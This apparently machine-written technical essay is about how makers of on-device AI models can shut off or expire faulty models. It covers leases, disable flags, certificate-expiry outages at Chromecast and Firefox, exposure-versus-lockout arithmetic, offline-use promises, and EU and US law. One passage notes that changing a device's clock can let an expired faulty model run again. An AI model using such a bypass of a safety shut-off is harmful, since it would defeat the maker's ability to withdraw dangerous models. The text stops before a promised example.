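Google had a similar accident with two streaming devices from 2015, the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio. On 9 March 2025, apps such as YouTube stopped sending video and music to them. According to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025), the apps showed a message that the device was untrusted, possibly because its firmware (built-in software) was outdated. Some owners thought Google had deliberately ended support.

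An expired certificate authority caused the Chromecast outage, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*. Google's apps relied on that authority to verify the devices. The hardware still worked, and people could still play video on it through unofficial apps such as VLC. Google could either change its apps to accept the old certificates or replace the certificates on the devices. Tom Hebb, a software engineer who had studied Chromecasts, suggested that a fix could take more than a month to prepare.

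Google responded faster than that. According to its forum updates (Google, 2025), it acknowledged the problem on 10 March, said on 11 March that it had identified the cause, began sending out new firmware on 13 March, and declared the problem fixed on 17 March. The security company Bitdefender reported that the firmware moved the devices to a new certificate authority that expires in 2045.

Many owners had already made the repair harder by factory-resetting their devices. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, points out that people have learnt to try this when hardware stops working. Google advised against it on 10 March, a day after the failure began. Owners who had reset a device couldn't set it up again until Google also updated the Google Home app, and that update didn't reach everyone until 20 March.

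Some owners reported on Google's forum that they could set up a reset Chromecast by changing their phone's date to before 9 March, although one still couldn't stream anything. Changing the date would also let an expired faulty model run again if its runtime relied on the phone's clock.

### Preventing an accidental shut-off

A model can also stop working on a date its maker didn't intend. Suppose the maker sets the model to expire after two years, but the certificate behind the package's signature expires after six months. If the runtime checks both dates, the model stops working after six months. The runtime could instead check that the certificate was valid when the maker signed the package. It would then need reliable evidence of the signing date, because someone who stole an old key could backdate a signature.

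After the Firefox accident, Mozilla planned to keep a list of everything in the browser that could expire. A model maker's list should include the certificates for packages, extensions and download servers, with the expiry date and the person responsible for each. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on test devices forward to see what happens when something expires. Firefox's replacement certificate was due to expire in 2025.

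Staggered expiry dates limit how many devices lose the model before someone notices a mistake. If a million devices have the same expiry date and the extension fails, they all lose the model at once. Each device's runtime could instead pick a random number from 0 to 29 and stop the model that many days before the signed date. Only about 33,000 devices would lose it on the first day, and the maker could repair the extension before most of the others were affected. The runtime must only subtract days, because adding them would let a faulty model run past its signed date. However, some offline users would lose a working model up to 29 days early.

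The maker should get warnings before users do. Connected devices can try to fetch the extension several weeks before the model expires and report how many days they have left. If the extension has been available for a week and few devices have accepted it, something is probably wrong with the file or the server. An offline device can't report anything, so its app should ask the user to connect while the model still works.

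The repair must not depend on the item that expired. If one certificate verifies both models and extensions, its expiry also invalidates the extension meant to fix the problem. The maker should sign extensions with a separate key and have a backup key that the runtime already trusts. The repair should reach people who have turned off usage statistics, whom Mozilla's research system couldn't reach. The maker should also test the repair on a newly reset device.

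A device with the wrong time may not be able to download the repair. Chromium's guide to timekeeping on ChromiumOS, Google's laptop operating system, warns that a clock wrong by only hours can disrupt some services, because secure connections rely on accurate time. A tablet that starts with a date from two years ago may reject the certificate of the maker's server as not yet valid. The runtime could first request the time over an ordinary connection, include a nonce in the request, and accept only a signed reply that repeats the nonce. It could then correct its own record of the time and download the extension.

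## Choosing how long a device may run without contact

A device that receives nothing from its maker can't detect whether the maker has withdrawn its model. Suppose a phone contacts the maker at 9:00 on 1 December and then goes offline. The model may be fine, or the maker may discover a fault at 9:01 and withdraw it. The phone has the same information either way, so unmodified software that would still run a working model on 20 December would also run a faulty one.

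To guarantee that no unmodified device runs a faulty model for more than L days after a shut-off order, a maker must prevent devices from running the model for more than L days after their last contact, because the order could come a minute after that contact. A maker who guarantees a shut-off within seven days can't also let a ship's crew use a translation model throughout a ten-day voyage without a connection. Encryption and attestation don't change this, because neither can deliver the order to an offline device. The only exceptions are faults that the device can detect by itself, such as repeated crashes.

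The lease period, the grace period and any clock error all count towards L. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases to keep copies of files consistent across many computers. In that design, the holder of a lease stops relying on it slightly early to allow for message delays and clock error. If a phone's clock might be wrong by a day, its runtime would have to stop the model after six days to keep a seven-day guarantee.

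A lease enforces its limit when the software works as designed. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for connecting AI agents across clouds and devices, tested five-second leases on a router. Entries that the system renewed every two seconds stayed available throughout the twelve-second test, while entries that it stopped renewing disappeared between 5.0 and 5.3 seconds after registration. The test confirms only that the timer works, because it involved no tampering or long disconnection.

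A device can have contact without an internet connection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide local AI systems into five groups, from permanently connected to air-gapped (no physical link to an outside network). Some sites without a normal connection receive signed files over a one-way link, and an air-gapped site may receive them on removable media. If an administrator brings the files on a USB stick once a month, any lease shorter than a month will lock the computers out between visits.

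### Failing open and failing closed

Whether a device fails open or closed when it can't make contact only determines who is affected by the uncertainty about its model. If it fails open, a faulty model can keep harming people, and if it fails closed, offline users can lose a model that works properly.

Gray and Cheriton's file server could avoid this choice by waiting. Before installing a new version of a program, it requested approval from every computer with a lease on the old version. If one didn't respond, the server delayed the installation until that computer's lease expired, so nobody used an outdated copy. A model maker can't postpone a fault this way, because the faulty model is already running when the maker discovers the fault.

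Gray and Cheriton also describe a system whose designers accepted the risk of failing open. An early version of the Andrew file system checked with the server every time a file was used. A later version in effect used leases that never expired, which was faster but could leave a computer with an outdated file after a communication failure.

### One million devices and one shut-off order

The drawbacks of each choice depend on how long devices go without contact. Suppose a maker has one million devices, all running a faulty model, and orders the model turned off. The table uses assumed figures to show exposure over the next 90 days, measured in device-days. A device-day is one day on which one device can run the faulty model, whether or not anyone uses it.

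| Next contact after the order | Devices | Average wait | Exposure with a flag alone | With a 7-day lease, at most | With a 30-day lease, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 900,000 | 0.5 days | 450,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 1 to 7 days | 70,000 | 4 days | 280,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| 7 to 30 days | 20,000 | 18.5 days | 370,000 | 140,000 | 370,000 |
| None within 90 days | 10,000 | Over 90 days | 900,000 | 70,000 | 300,000 |
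| Total | 1,000,000 | | 2,000,000 | 940,000 | 1,400,000 |

The calculation assumes that a device stops the model as soon as it makes contact, and that a device with a license renews it at every contact. The lease totals are maximums because they assume every device has a full lease left when the order is given, but most devices would have used part of theirs.

With a flag alone, 1% of the devices account for 45% of the exposure. A lease reduces exposure on these devices and on others that are out of contact for longer than the lease. It makes little difference to the 970,000 devices that make contact within a week. Shortening the time between fetches would help more with those. If the connected devices waited an average of six hours instead of twelve, exposure would fall by 225,000 device-days, and nobody would lose a working feature.

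### Lockouts when nothing is wrong

A lease also locks out devices when no model is faulty. To estimate how many, the maker needs to know how long devices have been out of contact. If people's habits aren't changing, that time has the same distribution as the time until their next contact.

If a phone connects every ten days, then at a random moment it is as likely to be two days past its last contact as two days from its next. LibreTexts' *Renewal-reward Processes and Ensemble-averages* proves the general result that, when events are separated by random gaps, the time since the last event and the time to the next have the same distribution in the long run. This is because a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere within a gap, whatever the gap's length.

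In the assumed fleet, 3% of devices will make no contact in the next seven days, so a flag published today will take more than a week to reach them. Under the same assumption, 3% have had no contact in the past seven days, so a seven-day lease has already locked them out. At any time, that lease locks out 30,000 devices, which adds up to 10.95 million device-days of lockout a year. A 30-day lease locks out 1% (10,000 devices), or 3.65 million device-days a year.

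The few per cent of devices that a disable flag fails to reach in time are the same ones that a lease would lock out, since a lease disables the feature on any device that goes too long without contact. If a maker is satisfied with a flag that reaches 97% of devices within a week, it needs no lease and locks nobody out. If it also wants to stop the other 3% within that week, it needs a one-week lease, which will lock out the same number of devices every week, even when there is no reason to disable the feature.

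The rule doesn't hold while habits are changing. If a maker released a model four days ago, no device has had it for a week, so a seven-day lease hasn't locked anyone out yet, but a flag published today could still miss 3% of the devices for the next week. The rule can also fail during holidays, because many people may go offline at the same time.

### When a lease is worth its lockouts

If the maker expects one faulty model a year, a seven-day lease prevents at least 1.06 million device-days of exposure compared with a flag alone, and causes 10.95 million device-days of lockout. The lease is worth having if a day of exposure is worse than about 10 days of lockout, and the threshold may be lower because 1.06 million is a minimum. For a 30-day lease, which prevents at least 600,000 device-days of exposure, the threshold is at most about 6 days of lockout.

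A lease is easier to justify when faults are more frequent, because lockouts cause the same harm each year however many faults occur. The table shows how many days of lockout one day of exposure must outweigh for a lease to be justified.

| Faulty models | 7-day lease, at most | 30-day lease, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 52 | 30 |
| One a year | 10 | 6 |
| Four a year | 2.6 | 1.5 |

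If a model writes clumsy summaries, a day with the fault may well be better than a day without the feature, so no lease is worthwhile at any of these rates. If a call assistant sends private conversations to strangers, a day of exposure could easily be worse than 100 days without the assistant. A seven-day lease would then be justified even if such a fault occurred only once every five years.

The maximums can't show whether seven days is better than 30, because they overstate the exposure under each lease by a different amount. The steady state gives a better estimate. Let S(t) be the share of devices that make no contact within t days of the order. After t days, these devices are still exposed unless their leases have run out. The leases that have run out belong to devices with no contact for the past L days, and in a steady state their share is always S(L). The share still exposed is therefore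 S(t) − S(L), and adding this up over the length of the lease gives:

average exposure per device = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt − L × S(L)

For a seven-day lease, the integral equals the table's maximum, 0.94 days per device. Subtracting 7 × 0.03 leaves 0.73 days, or 730,000 device-days for the fleet. For a 30-day lease, the result is 1.1 million device-days.

Shortening the lease from 30 days to seven therefore prevents another 370,000 device-days of exposure and adds 7.3 million device-days of lockout. That is worthwhile only if a day of exposure is worse than about 20 days of lockout. If a maker considers a day of exposure 12 times as bad as a day of lockout, a seven-day lease is better than no lease, but a 30-day lease is better than either.

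These results depend heavily on the 10,000 devices that make no contact for 90 days. If they are all broken or unused, neither exposure nor lockout on them matters. A 30-day lease would then achieve nothing, and a seven-day lease would be worthwhile only above the same threshold of about 20. But if people use all 10,000 every day and keep them offline for a year after the order, the exposure with a flag alone rises to 4.75 million device-days. The thresholds then fall to at most 2.9 for a seven-day lease and 1.1 for a 30-day lease.

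The maker can't tell from its server records whether a tablet that has stopped connecting is broken or is used every day in a clinic without a connection. It can learn something from devices that reconnect, if each one reports how long it was offline and how many times its model ran during that time. The report doesn't need to include anything the user wrote or said. Devices that never reconnect will still be missing from the figures.

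### How long real devices stay out of contact

Data from Firefox suggest that the assumed fleet may be too well connected. *Main Ping Submission and Recording Delays by Channel* analysed a 1% sample of the usage reports that Mozilla received on 10 January 2017. Firefox saves each report and sends it when it can. The analysis attributes delays in the reports mainly to the time when Firefox isn't open, and partly to failed attempts to send them.

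For Nightly, the most experimental version of Firefox, 80% of reports arrived within 6 hours and 90% within 18 hours. For the beta version, 80% took just over 24 hours to arrive and 90% took more than 96 hours. If a fleet of one million devices followed the beta pattern, a four-day lease would lock out more than 100,000 devices, whereas the seven-day lease in the assumed fleet locks out 30,000.

The comparison is rough because the analysis counted reports, not devices. Frequent Firefox users send more reports, which makes the delays look shorter, and browsers that never came back aren't in the sample. But the delay starts when the browser saves a report, often at the end of a session, rather than at a random moment, which can make the delays look longer.

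Crash reports from the ordinary release version show a similar delay. According to *Crash Ping Submission and Recording Delays by Channel*, Firefox recorded over 70% of crashes in the release and beta versions within a day and over 80% within two days, but took at least four days to reach 90%.

The main risk comes from devices that people use offline. A closed browser is less of a problem, because nobody is using its models and it can fetch a disable flag before the first inference when the user reopens it. The Firefox figures don't separate devices used offline from devices that were switched off, so a maker can't use them to set a lease without its own data.

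A device can also be online long enough to receive an order but not a replacement model. Redmondmag's *Windows Devices Need 2 Hours of Continuous Connectivity for Update Compliance* (2022) reports that a Windows device needs six hours online after an update's release to install it reliably, including two continuous hours. Microsoft explains that downloads can resume after an interruption, but some other steps must restart if the device shuts down. About half of out-of-date Windows devices hadn't been connected long enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Says Windows May Need up to 8 Hours to Update*.

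Suppose someone connects a laptop for ten minutes a day. It can fetch a disable flag or renew a license on the first day, since both involve only small files. It would take 36 days to accumulate six hours online and would never be online for two hours straight. A maker who used update statistics to estimate contact times would therefore overestimate how often a lease would lock users out. The same statistics are better for estimating how long users would have to wait for a repaired model.

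### What browsers learned from revoking certificates

Browser makers have faced the same choice for decades with website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that links a website's name to a cryptographic key, and browsers accept it until its expiry date. If someone steals the key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it, but the revocation has to reach each browser. For years, browsers checked a certificate with the issuer's server when they connected to a website, and accepted it if they got no response, which is called failing open.

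Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, argued in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) that this revocation check was worthless, like a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker with a stolen key normally has to intercept the victim's connection to the website to use it, and someone who can do that can usually block the check too. The check also took about 300 milliseconds at the median and revealed to the issuer which websites people visited.

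Failing closed would have caused other problems. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives the example of hotel Wi-Fi, where the login page often needs a certificate but the network blocks the issuer's server until the guest has logged in. A browser that failed closed could not open the login page. An attacker could also take many websites offline by overloading a single issuer's server.

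Langley's argument applies to a disable flag only when someone is trying to block it, as in a freeze attack. Most phones that miss a flag are simply switched off, out of range or on a plane, and the flag will take effect once they reconnect. Langley makes a similar exception for signed programs. Someone who emails a malicious program often can't interfere with the recipient's connection, so a revocation check is useful even if it fails open.

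Chrome replaced most of these checks with a list of important revocations that it downloads in advance. To hide a revocation from the browser, an attacker then has to block every update from the revocation onward, not just one check during the attack. A maker can get the same advantage by having devices fetch and store disable flags regularly, instead of checking the server only when someone uses the model.

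Firefox has since shown that such a list can be complete. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), desktop versions of Firefox now store a compressed record of all revoked certificates and update it every 12 hours, with updates averaging 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's list took 600 kilobytes and covered about 1% of the roughly four million revocations. Because Firefox checks its own copy, it no longer has to reveal which websites the user visits or wait for an answer.

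This is good evidence that a downloaded list works on connected devices, but weaker evidence that it works on offline ones. A browser needs a connection to visit a website, so when a revoked certificate could do harm, the browser can usually fetch a recent list too, whereas an on-device model can do harm without any connection.

### Shorter certificates

In 2014, Langley suggested that certificates valid for only a few days would make revocation largely unnecessary. The industry has been moving in that direction. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to reduce the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

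The ballot argues that revocation works only if several parties act in time, and that they often don't. But it calls expiry dates and their enforcement by browsers "incredibly reliable". According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, made certificates that last 160 hours, just under seven days, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that a stolen key could otherwise remain useful for up to 90 days, because revocation doesn't reach everyone. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the short certificates the default, since some website owners can't renew that often.

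Let's Encrypt originally chose a 90-day certificate lifetime for a similar reason. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, 90 days was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand. Automatic renewal has since become much more common, so the organisation is more comfortable with shorter lifetimes. A model maker could also start with a long lease and shorten it once it can see from its own data that few devices in use would miss a renewal.

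However, a six-day certificate doesn't prove that a six-day model lease would be acceptable. A web server has to be online to do its job, so it can nearly always reach the issuer to renew. A phone may be offline when its owner needs an on-device model, for example to translate a sign in a place with no signal.

Certificates also show how the timing of renewal affects how long a device can stay offline. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, mentions the fairly common practice of renewing a certificate after two-thirds of its life. A 45-day certificate is then renewed on day 30, which leaves 15 days to fix a failed renewal. A phone that followed this practice with a seven-day lease could go offline just before renewal, with only about two days and eight hours left. If it renewed at every contact instead, it would start each offline period with the full seven days. Renewing early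 doesn't weaken the seven-day guarantee, because the server refuses every renewal once the maker has withdrawn the model.

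## Keeping a promise that the feature works offline

Makers of on-device AI often promise that it works offline without stating for how long. Google tells developers who use Gemini Nano through ML Kit that "Functionality remains the same without reliable internet connection". A table in Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox* lists "Internet required" as "No" for on-device AI. Apple (2025) says that app features built on its own language model through the Foundation Models framework are "available offline". Microsoft tells developers that if they put a model in an app with its Foundry Local software, "your app works offline".

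None of these promises mentions a time limit or a shut-off, so a customer could reasonably expect the feature to work for as long as the device does. A lease added in a later update would break that expectation.

### Conditions on the promise

The device needs a connection to download the model. Foundry Local downloads a model the first time an app runs it, and may also download software for the device's hardware. It also fetches its catalog of models from the internet, and Microsoft tells developers to check their connection if a model isn't found in the catalog. A developer should therefore test whether the app can start in airplane mode with a model it has already stored. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano when a website or extension first uses a feature that depends on it, so someone who first tries Chrome's summariser on a plane has no model to run.

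Other conditions concern the device and its settings. Google supports its summaries only on listed phones and tablets. Apple's framework needs a compatible device with Apple Intelligence turned on, and in September 2025 it supported nine languages. Users can discover these limits before they leave home. Google also limits how much battery each app may use for AI over a long period, such as a day, and users are less likely to know about this quota. An app that exceeds it gets an error, which could happen in the middle of a long flight.

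A device can also lose a model it already has. Chrome deletes Gemini Nano when free disk space runs low, and Google warns developers that this can happen "even mid-session". Chrome then waits for an app to request the model before downloading it again. A traveller who fills a laptop with videos can therefore lose offline summaries until they are next online. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes a Google spokesperson giving the public the same warning, after reports about how much storage the model uses.

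Users can remove models themselves. Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) describes a setting that deletes the model and stops the features that need it, though many users didn't have the setting in May. Firefox users can also delete models, but the browser needs a connection to download a model again when they next use the feature.

### Four meanings of "works offline"

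A maker who advertises that a feature works offline may mean that the user's data stays on the device, that the feature survives a short outage, that it runs for a stated time without connecting, or that it runs forever. Customers may not know which. In a release post, Microsoft (2026) combines two of these meanings: "Works offline — user data never leaves the device". The table shows which controls are compatible with each promise.

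| Promise | Disable flag | License check | Attestation | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User data stays on the device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works through a short outage | If it fails open | If the lease and grace period outlast the outage | At download or renewal | If the date doesn't fall during the outage |
| Works for 30 days without contact | If it fails open for 30 days | If every offline period starts with 30 days left | At download or renewal | If at least 30 days always remain |
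| Works forever | If it always fails open | No | At download only | No, except a soft date that only warns |

None of the controls requires the user's messages or recordings, so a maker can use any of them and still keep the user's data on the device. But switching off the model could break a promise to keep that data local. Google's *Hybrid inference* describes a setting that sends requests to a cloud model when the local one is unavailable, so an app with this setting could start uploading private text after a shut-off. Google also offers a mode that returns an error instead.

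A seven-day lease makes it easy to keep a promise that the feature will work through a short outage, such as in a train tunnel or during an evening without broadband, if the phone renews the lease early.

A promise that the feature will work offline for a stated time needs more care. If the license server fails for two days just before a ship sails, a phone with a 30-day lease starts the voyage with only 28 days left. The app should therefore show the date offline use ends, so the passenger can check it before leaving. An expiry date built into the model can cause a larger shortfall. If a model expires on 1 March and its owner goes offline on 20 February, they get nine days of use. To keep a 30-day promise, the maker would have to publish each extension more than 30 days before the old expiry date and make sure devices install it in time.

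If a phone's clock may gain or lose up to a day, the runtime has to count 31 days to be sure of giving the user 30. If the clock runs slow, 32 days could pass before it counts 31. A maker who promises 30 days of offline use can therefore guarantee only that a shut-off order will take effect within 32 days.

A maker can promise that the feature will work forever only if its disable flag always fails open. The maker then can't limit how long a phone that stays offline runs a faulty model. This may be a good tradeoff for a photo search tool. Failing open also protects customers if the maker goes out of business, because the feature keeps working without a server.

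### What a check-in reveals

A check-in shows the maker that the device is in use, even if it contains nothing the user wrote. It also gives the maker the time and the device's network address, which often indicates a city. A license tied to one device reveals more, because every renewal contains the same device key and the maker can link the renewals into a history. A year of daily renewals could show when the owner travelled and when the device was switched off.

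The name of the model may also be sensitive. A license for live captions suggests someone in the household is deaf, and one for translation between two particular languages may suggest where a family comes from.

How much a check-in tells the maker depends on what the software already sends. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano whenever the browser starts, and for new LoRA weights every day. If the maker put a disable flag in the reply to an existing request like these, the maker would learn almost nothing more. But a check-in from a hearing aid or kitchen appliance that otherwise never contacts its maker would give the maker new information.

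Mozilla says of on-device AI in its comparison table that "No data is sent to the servers". This is a fair description of the text or images the model processes. A reader could also take it to mean that Firefox never contacts a server about its models, but the browser downloads both the models and the list of addresses it may load them from. A maker that uses check-ins should promise that it doesn't receive what the user writes or says, and avoid promising that nothing leaves the device.

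Frequent renewal gives the user the longest time offline but creates the most records. A phone that renews daily leaves about 365 records a year, compared with 52 for weekly renewal.

A maker can avoid much of this trade-off by publishing one signed extension for everyone, like the ones that move a model's expiry date. The device can download it without identifying itself. If the same file covers all of the maker's models, the request doesn't reveal which one the owner uses. Devices should also fetch the file on a timer, because a request sent each time someone opens the captions would show when they were having conversations. The server still receives the device's network address, but the maker can delete it promptly or hide it by routing requests through another company.

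A shared extension can't enforce payment or require attestation. A maker who also wants to do either needs a separate license, and should tell customers that it is there to check payment or the device's software.

### Check-ins on game consoles

Customers objected strongly to a required online check-in when Microsoft announced the Xbox One in 2013. Tribbey (2013), in *Microsoft Abandons Always-Connected Xbox One Strategy*, reports that owners would have had to connect once every 24 hours to play their games, which was in effect a one-day lease. According to a business-school case study by Roese and Meagher, players were already wary because a version of SimCity that needed a constant connection had been a disaster earlier that year.

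Microsoft unveiled the Xbox One on 21 May 2013 and dropped its daily online check on 19 June, before the console went on sale. Xbox (2013) promised that after a one-time set-up, owners could play any disc-based game "without ever connecting online again". The set-up still required an update from the internet, as Cheat Code Central reported.

Without the daily check, families couldn't share downloaded games as Microsoft had planned, and anyone playing a disc-based game had to keep the disc in the console. The disc replaced the check as proof that the player had the game. An AI model has no equivalent, because nothing stored on a phone can prove that the model's maker hasn't found a fault since the phone last contacted it.

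The backlash is only partial evidence of how people would react to safety leases. Microsoft's check protected sales, and the company also planned limits on sharing and reselling games, so the connection requirement wasn't the only cause of the anger. People may be more willing to accept a check that protects them from a dangerous model. They would probably still object to a one-day limit, since a weekend without a signal would lock them out.

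Microsoft's promise failed for some customers 13 years later. On 26 July 2026, a licensing service that Xbox depended on broke down, and players couldn't sign in or start games they had bought. *Microsoft Vows To Fix Xbox Licensing Glitch After 16-Hour Gaming Outage* (HotHardware, 2026) reports that some disc-based games stopped working too. *Microsoft still doesn't know why the Xbox outage stopped physical games* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Xbox's technology chief, Scott Van Vliet, said disc checks were never supposed to block play. Some consoles had failed to use license information they had already stored, and Microsoft promised an update to fix this.

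The Xbox was designed to work without the server, but the design relied on code that many consoles seldom needed. A maker of on-device AI should regularly test the equivalent code in its own product, and not only in airplane mode. A phone that is online but receives errors from the license server may behave differently from one with no connection.

After a PlayStation update in March 2026, newly bought digital games showed a 30-day license timer, which upset customers. Maruccia reports in *Sony's latest PlayStation DRM policy is causing widespread confusion* that Sony's support chatbot told customers they would have to connect periodically. Sony then said that each game needs one online check after purchase and none after that, according to The Shortcut's *Sony has addressed the PS5’s controversial Xbox One-like DRM feature* (2026). Sony didn't explain the timer, but some players suspected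 that it was meant to stop people from getting a refund and keeping the game.

A maker who adds a lease to an existing AI feature should expect users to find it, and should explain it before the update arrives. The maker should also give support staff and chatbots the same explanation.

### When losing the feature is dangerous

Some people need on-device AI in places where they have no connection and no substitute. A deaf patient may need live captions to follow a doctor when a storm has cut off the mobile network. A nurse at a remote clinic may need a translation model to ask a patient about allergies. Locking these people out of the feature could do as much harm as giving them a faulty model.

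Whether a faulty model is better than none depends on the fault. If a caption model makes more mistakes with one accent, a patient who relies on captions is better off with them and a warning than with nothing. If a medical app confuses milligrams with micrograms, its dose could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, and a nurse is safer using a printed table.

A fault that leaks data over the internet can't leak any while the phone is offline. The maker can therefore let the captions run offline, as long as the runtime fetches the disable flag after the phone reconnects and before it allows the feature to send anything.

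An offline device can't receive notice of any of these faults, so the maker has to decide in advance what happens when the lease runs out. A captioning app could show a warning and continue, but a dose calculator should probably stop and direct the user to another source of information.

A user who knows they will be offline could request a longer lease before leaving. In the previous section's example of one million devices, suppose 2,000 people get a 60-day travel lease instead of the usual seven days. This would add at most 106,000 device-days of exposure, because each of their phones could run a faulty model for 53 more days. A 30-day lease for everyone would add about 370,000 device-days and still be too short for these travellers. The maker would learn from the request that the user is going away, so the app shouldn't ask where or why.

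A travel lease doesn't help someone who loses their connection without warning, so the maker could also keep a simpler model on the device that runs without a lease. Google's ML Kit has two modes of speech recognition. The basic mode uses an older type of on-device model and works on most phones with Android 12 or later, while the advanced mode uses a newer generative model and initially required a Pixel 10. An app could require a lease only for the advanced mode, so that a deaf user would still have captions during a lockout, though poorer ones.

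### European duties to stop a faulty model

According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system that doesn't comply with the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider will also have to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. These requirements don't apply yet. People who use the system privately don't count as deployers under the Act, so Article 20 doesn't guarantee that they will hear about the fault.

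This duty was to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

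Most phone features will probably never be covered. Under the regulation, an AI system whose only purpose is to assist users or add convenience doesn't perform a safety function, so one of the main routes to high-risk status doesn't apply to a typical summariser or photo editor. A model that helps diagnose a disease is more likely to qualify.

It is unclear whether a 30-day lease would meet Article 20's requirement to act "immediately". A maker who publishes the order within an hour has acted immediately, even though some offline devices will keep running the model for weeks. A maker who built no way to stop the model would have a weaker defence.

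Other European rules already apply. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has required makers of dangerous consumer products to take corrective action and warn consumers, and medical devices have their own recall rules. On 2 December 2026, the AI Act's ban took effect on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It covers a general image model if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, which include measures to correct reported misuse. The law firm Cooley (2026) says systems already on the market are not exempt. The maker of an on-device image generator therefore has a strong legal reason to build a way to replace a broken filter or switch off the model.

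### Liability for leaving it on or turning it off

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* sets new rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products, which now include software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so it generally won't cover an app already on sale by then. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or the loss of property or personal data files, so a false headline alone wouldn't qualify.

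A maker who can send updates still has control of the product under the directive, and can be liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. No definition makes clear whether a disable flag counts as an update. But if a maker knew its model was recommending dangerous doses and didn't use its off-switch, an injured user's lawyer would raise that failure.

The maker may also be liable for turning off a model that works. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the needs of its intended users and, if it is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. Suppose an app alerts its deaf owner when it hears a smoke alarm, and its lease runs out while the owner's broadband is down. If there is then a fire, a court could find the app defective even though the lease worked as designed.

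Courts must also consider how the maker presented the product, so clear instructions and warnings count in the maker's favour. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so adding a disclaimer to an offline promise would do little to protect the maker.

### European limits on taking a feature away

Consumer law also restricts a maker who has already sold the feature. *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, which has applied since January 2022, covers contracts for digital content such as apps. Under Article 19, a trader who supplies content over a period of time may make changes that aren't needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The trader must also inform the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra.

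If the change harms the consumer's use of the product in more than a minor way, the trader must give notice reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. Removing translation from a translation app is more than a minor harm, though removing one summary button from a large office app may not be.

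Advance notice is difficult when a model is already harming people. A maker could argue that an emergency shut-off is needed to keep the product in line with the contract, in which case these conditions wouldn't apply. But the customer would still lose a promised feature, and could probably seek a price reduction or end the contract because of that. Traders can avoid the right to cancel by letting customers keep the old version, but only if that version still meets the contract, which a dangerous model would not.

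Article 19 does not cover every on-device model. A model sold as part of a phone generally falls under a separate directive on the sale of goods. A free app may be outside the rules altogether if it collects no personal data beyond what it needs to work. Someone who pays once for a model that should run forever isn't clearly receiving it "over a period of time", so the maker may not be able to rely on the article's permission to change the model.

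### American rules on deceptive claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it's likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choice. Leaving out an important condition can also be deceptive, and fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline.

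A maker who advertises a translator for remote travel as working offline, but mentions its seven-day lease only in the terms of service, takes a risk, because the time limit matters to the very customers the advertisement is meant to attract. A promise that the translator will work through a short outage is easier to defend, as long as the advertisement makes that limit clear.

Congress may consider a stricter rule for games. According to Gamereactor's *US Proposal Could Require Offline Modes Before Servers Shut Down* (2026), Representative Ritchie Torres announced a bill in October that would have the commission write rules protecting people's ability to keep playing games they buy, which could include requiring an offline mode before a company shuts down its servers. When Ubisoft's The Crew went offline in 2024, buyers could no longer play even its single-player campaign. The bill concerns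 games, not AI models, and Torres had not yet introduced it when Gamereactor reported on it.

### Wording a maker can keep

A maker should publish its offline promise where customers see it before they buy, and repeat the reasons for a shut-off in the contract. The reasons should be specific, because a clause such as "We may change or remove features at any time" gives customers no idea what to expect and is unlikely to count as a valid reason under Article 19.

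The following promise would suit a paid translation app with a 30-day lease. To keep it, the maker has to allow for clock errors and let the phone renew the lease every time it contacts the server.

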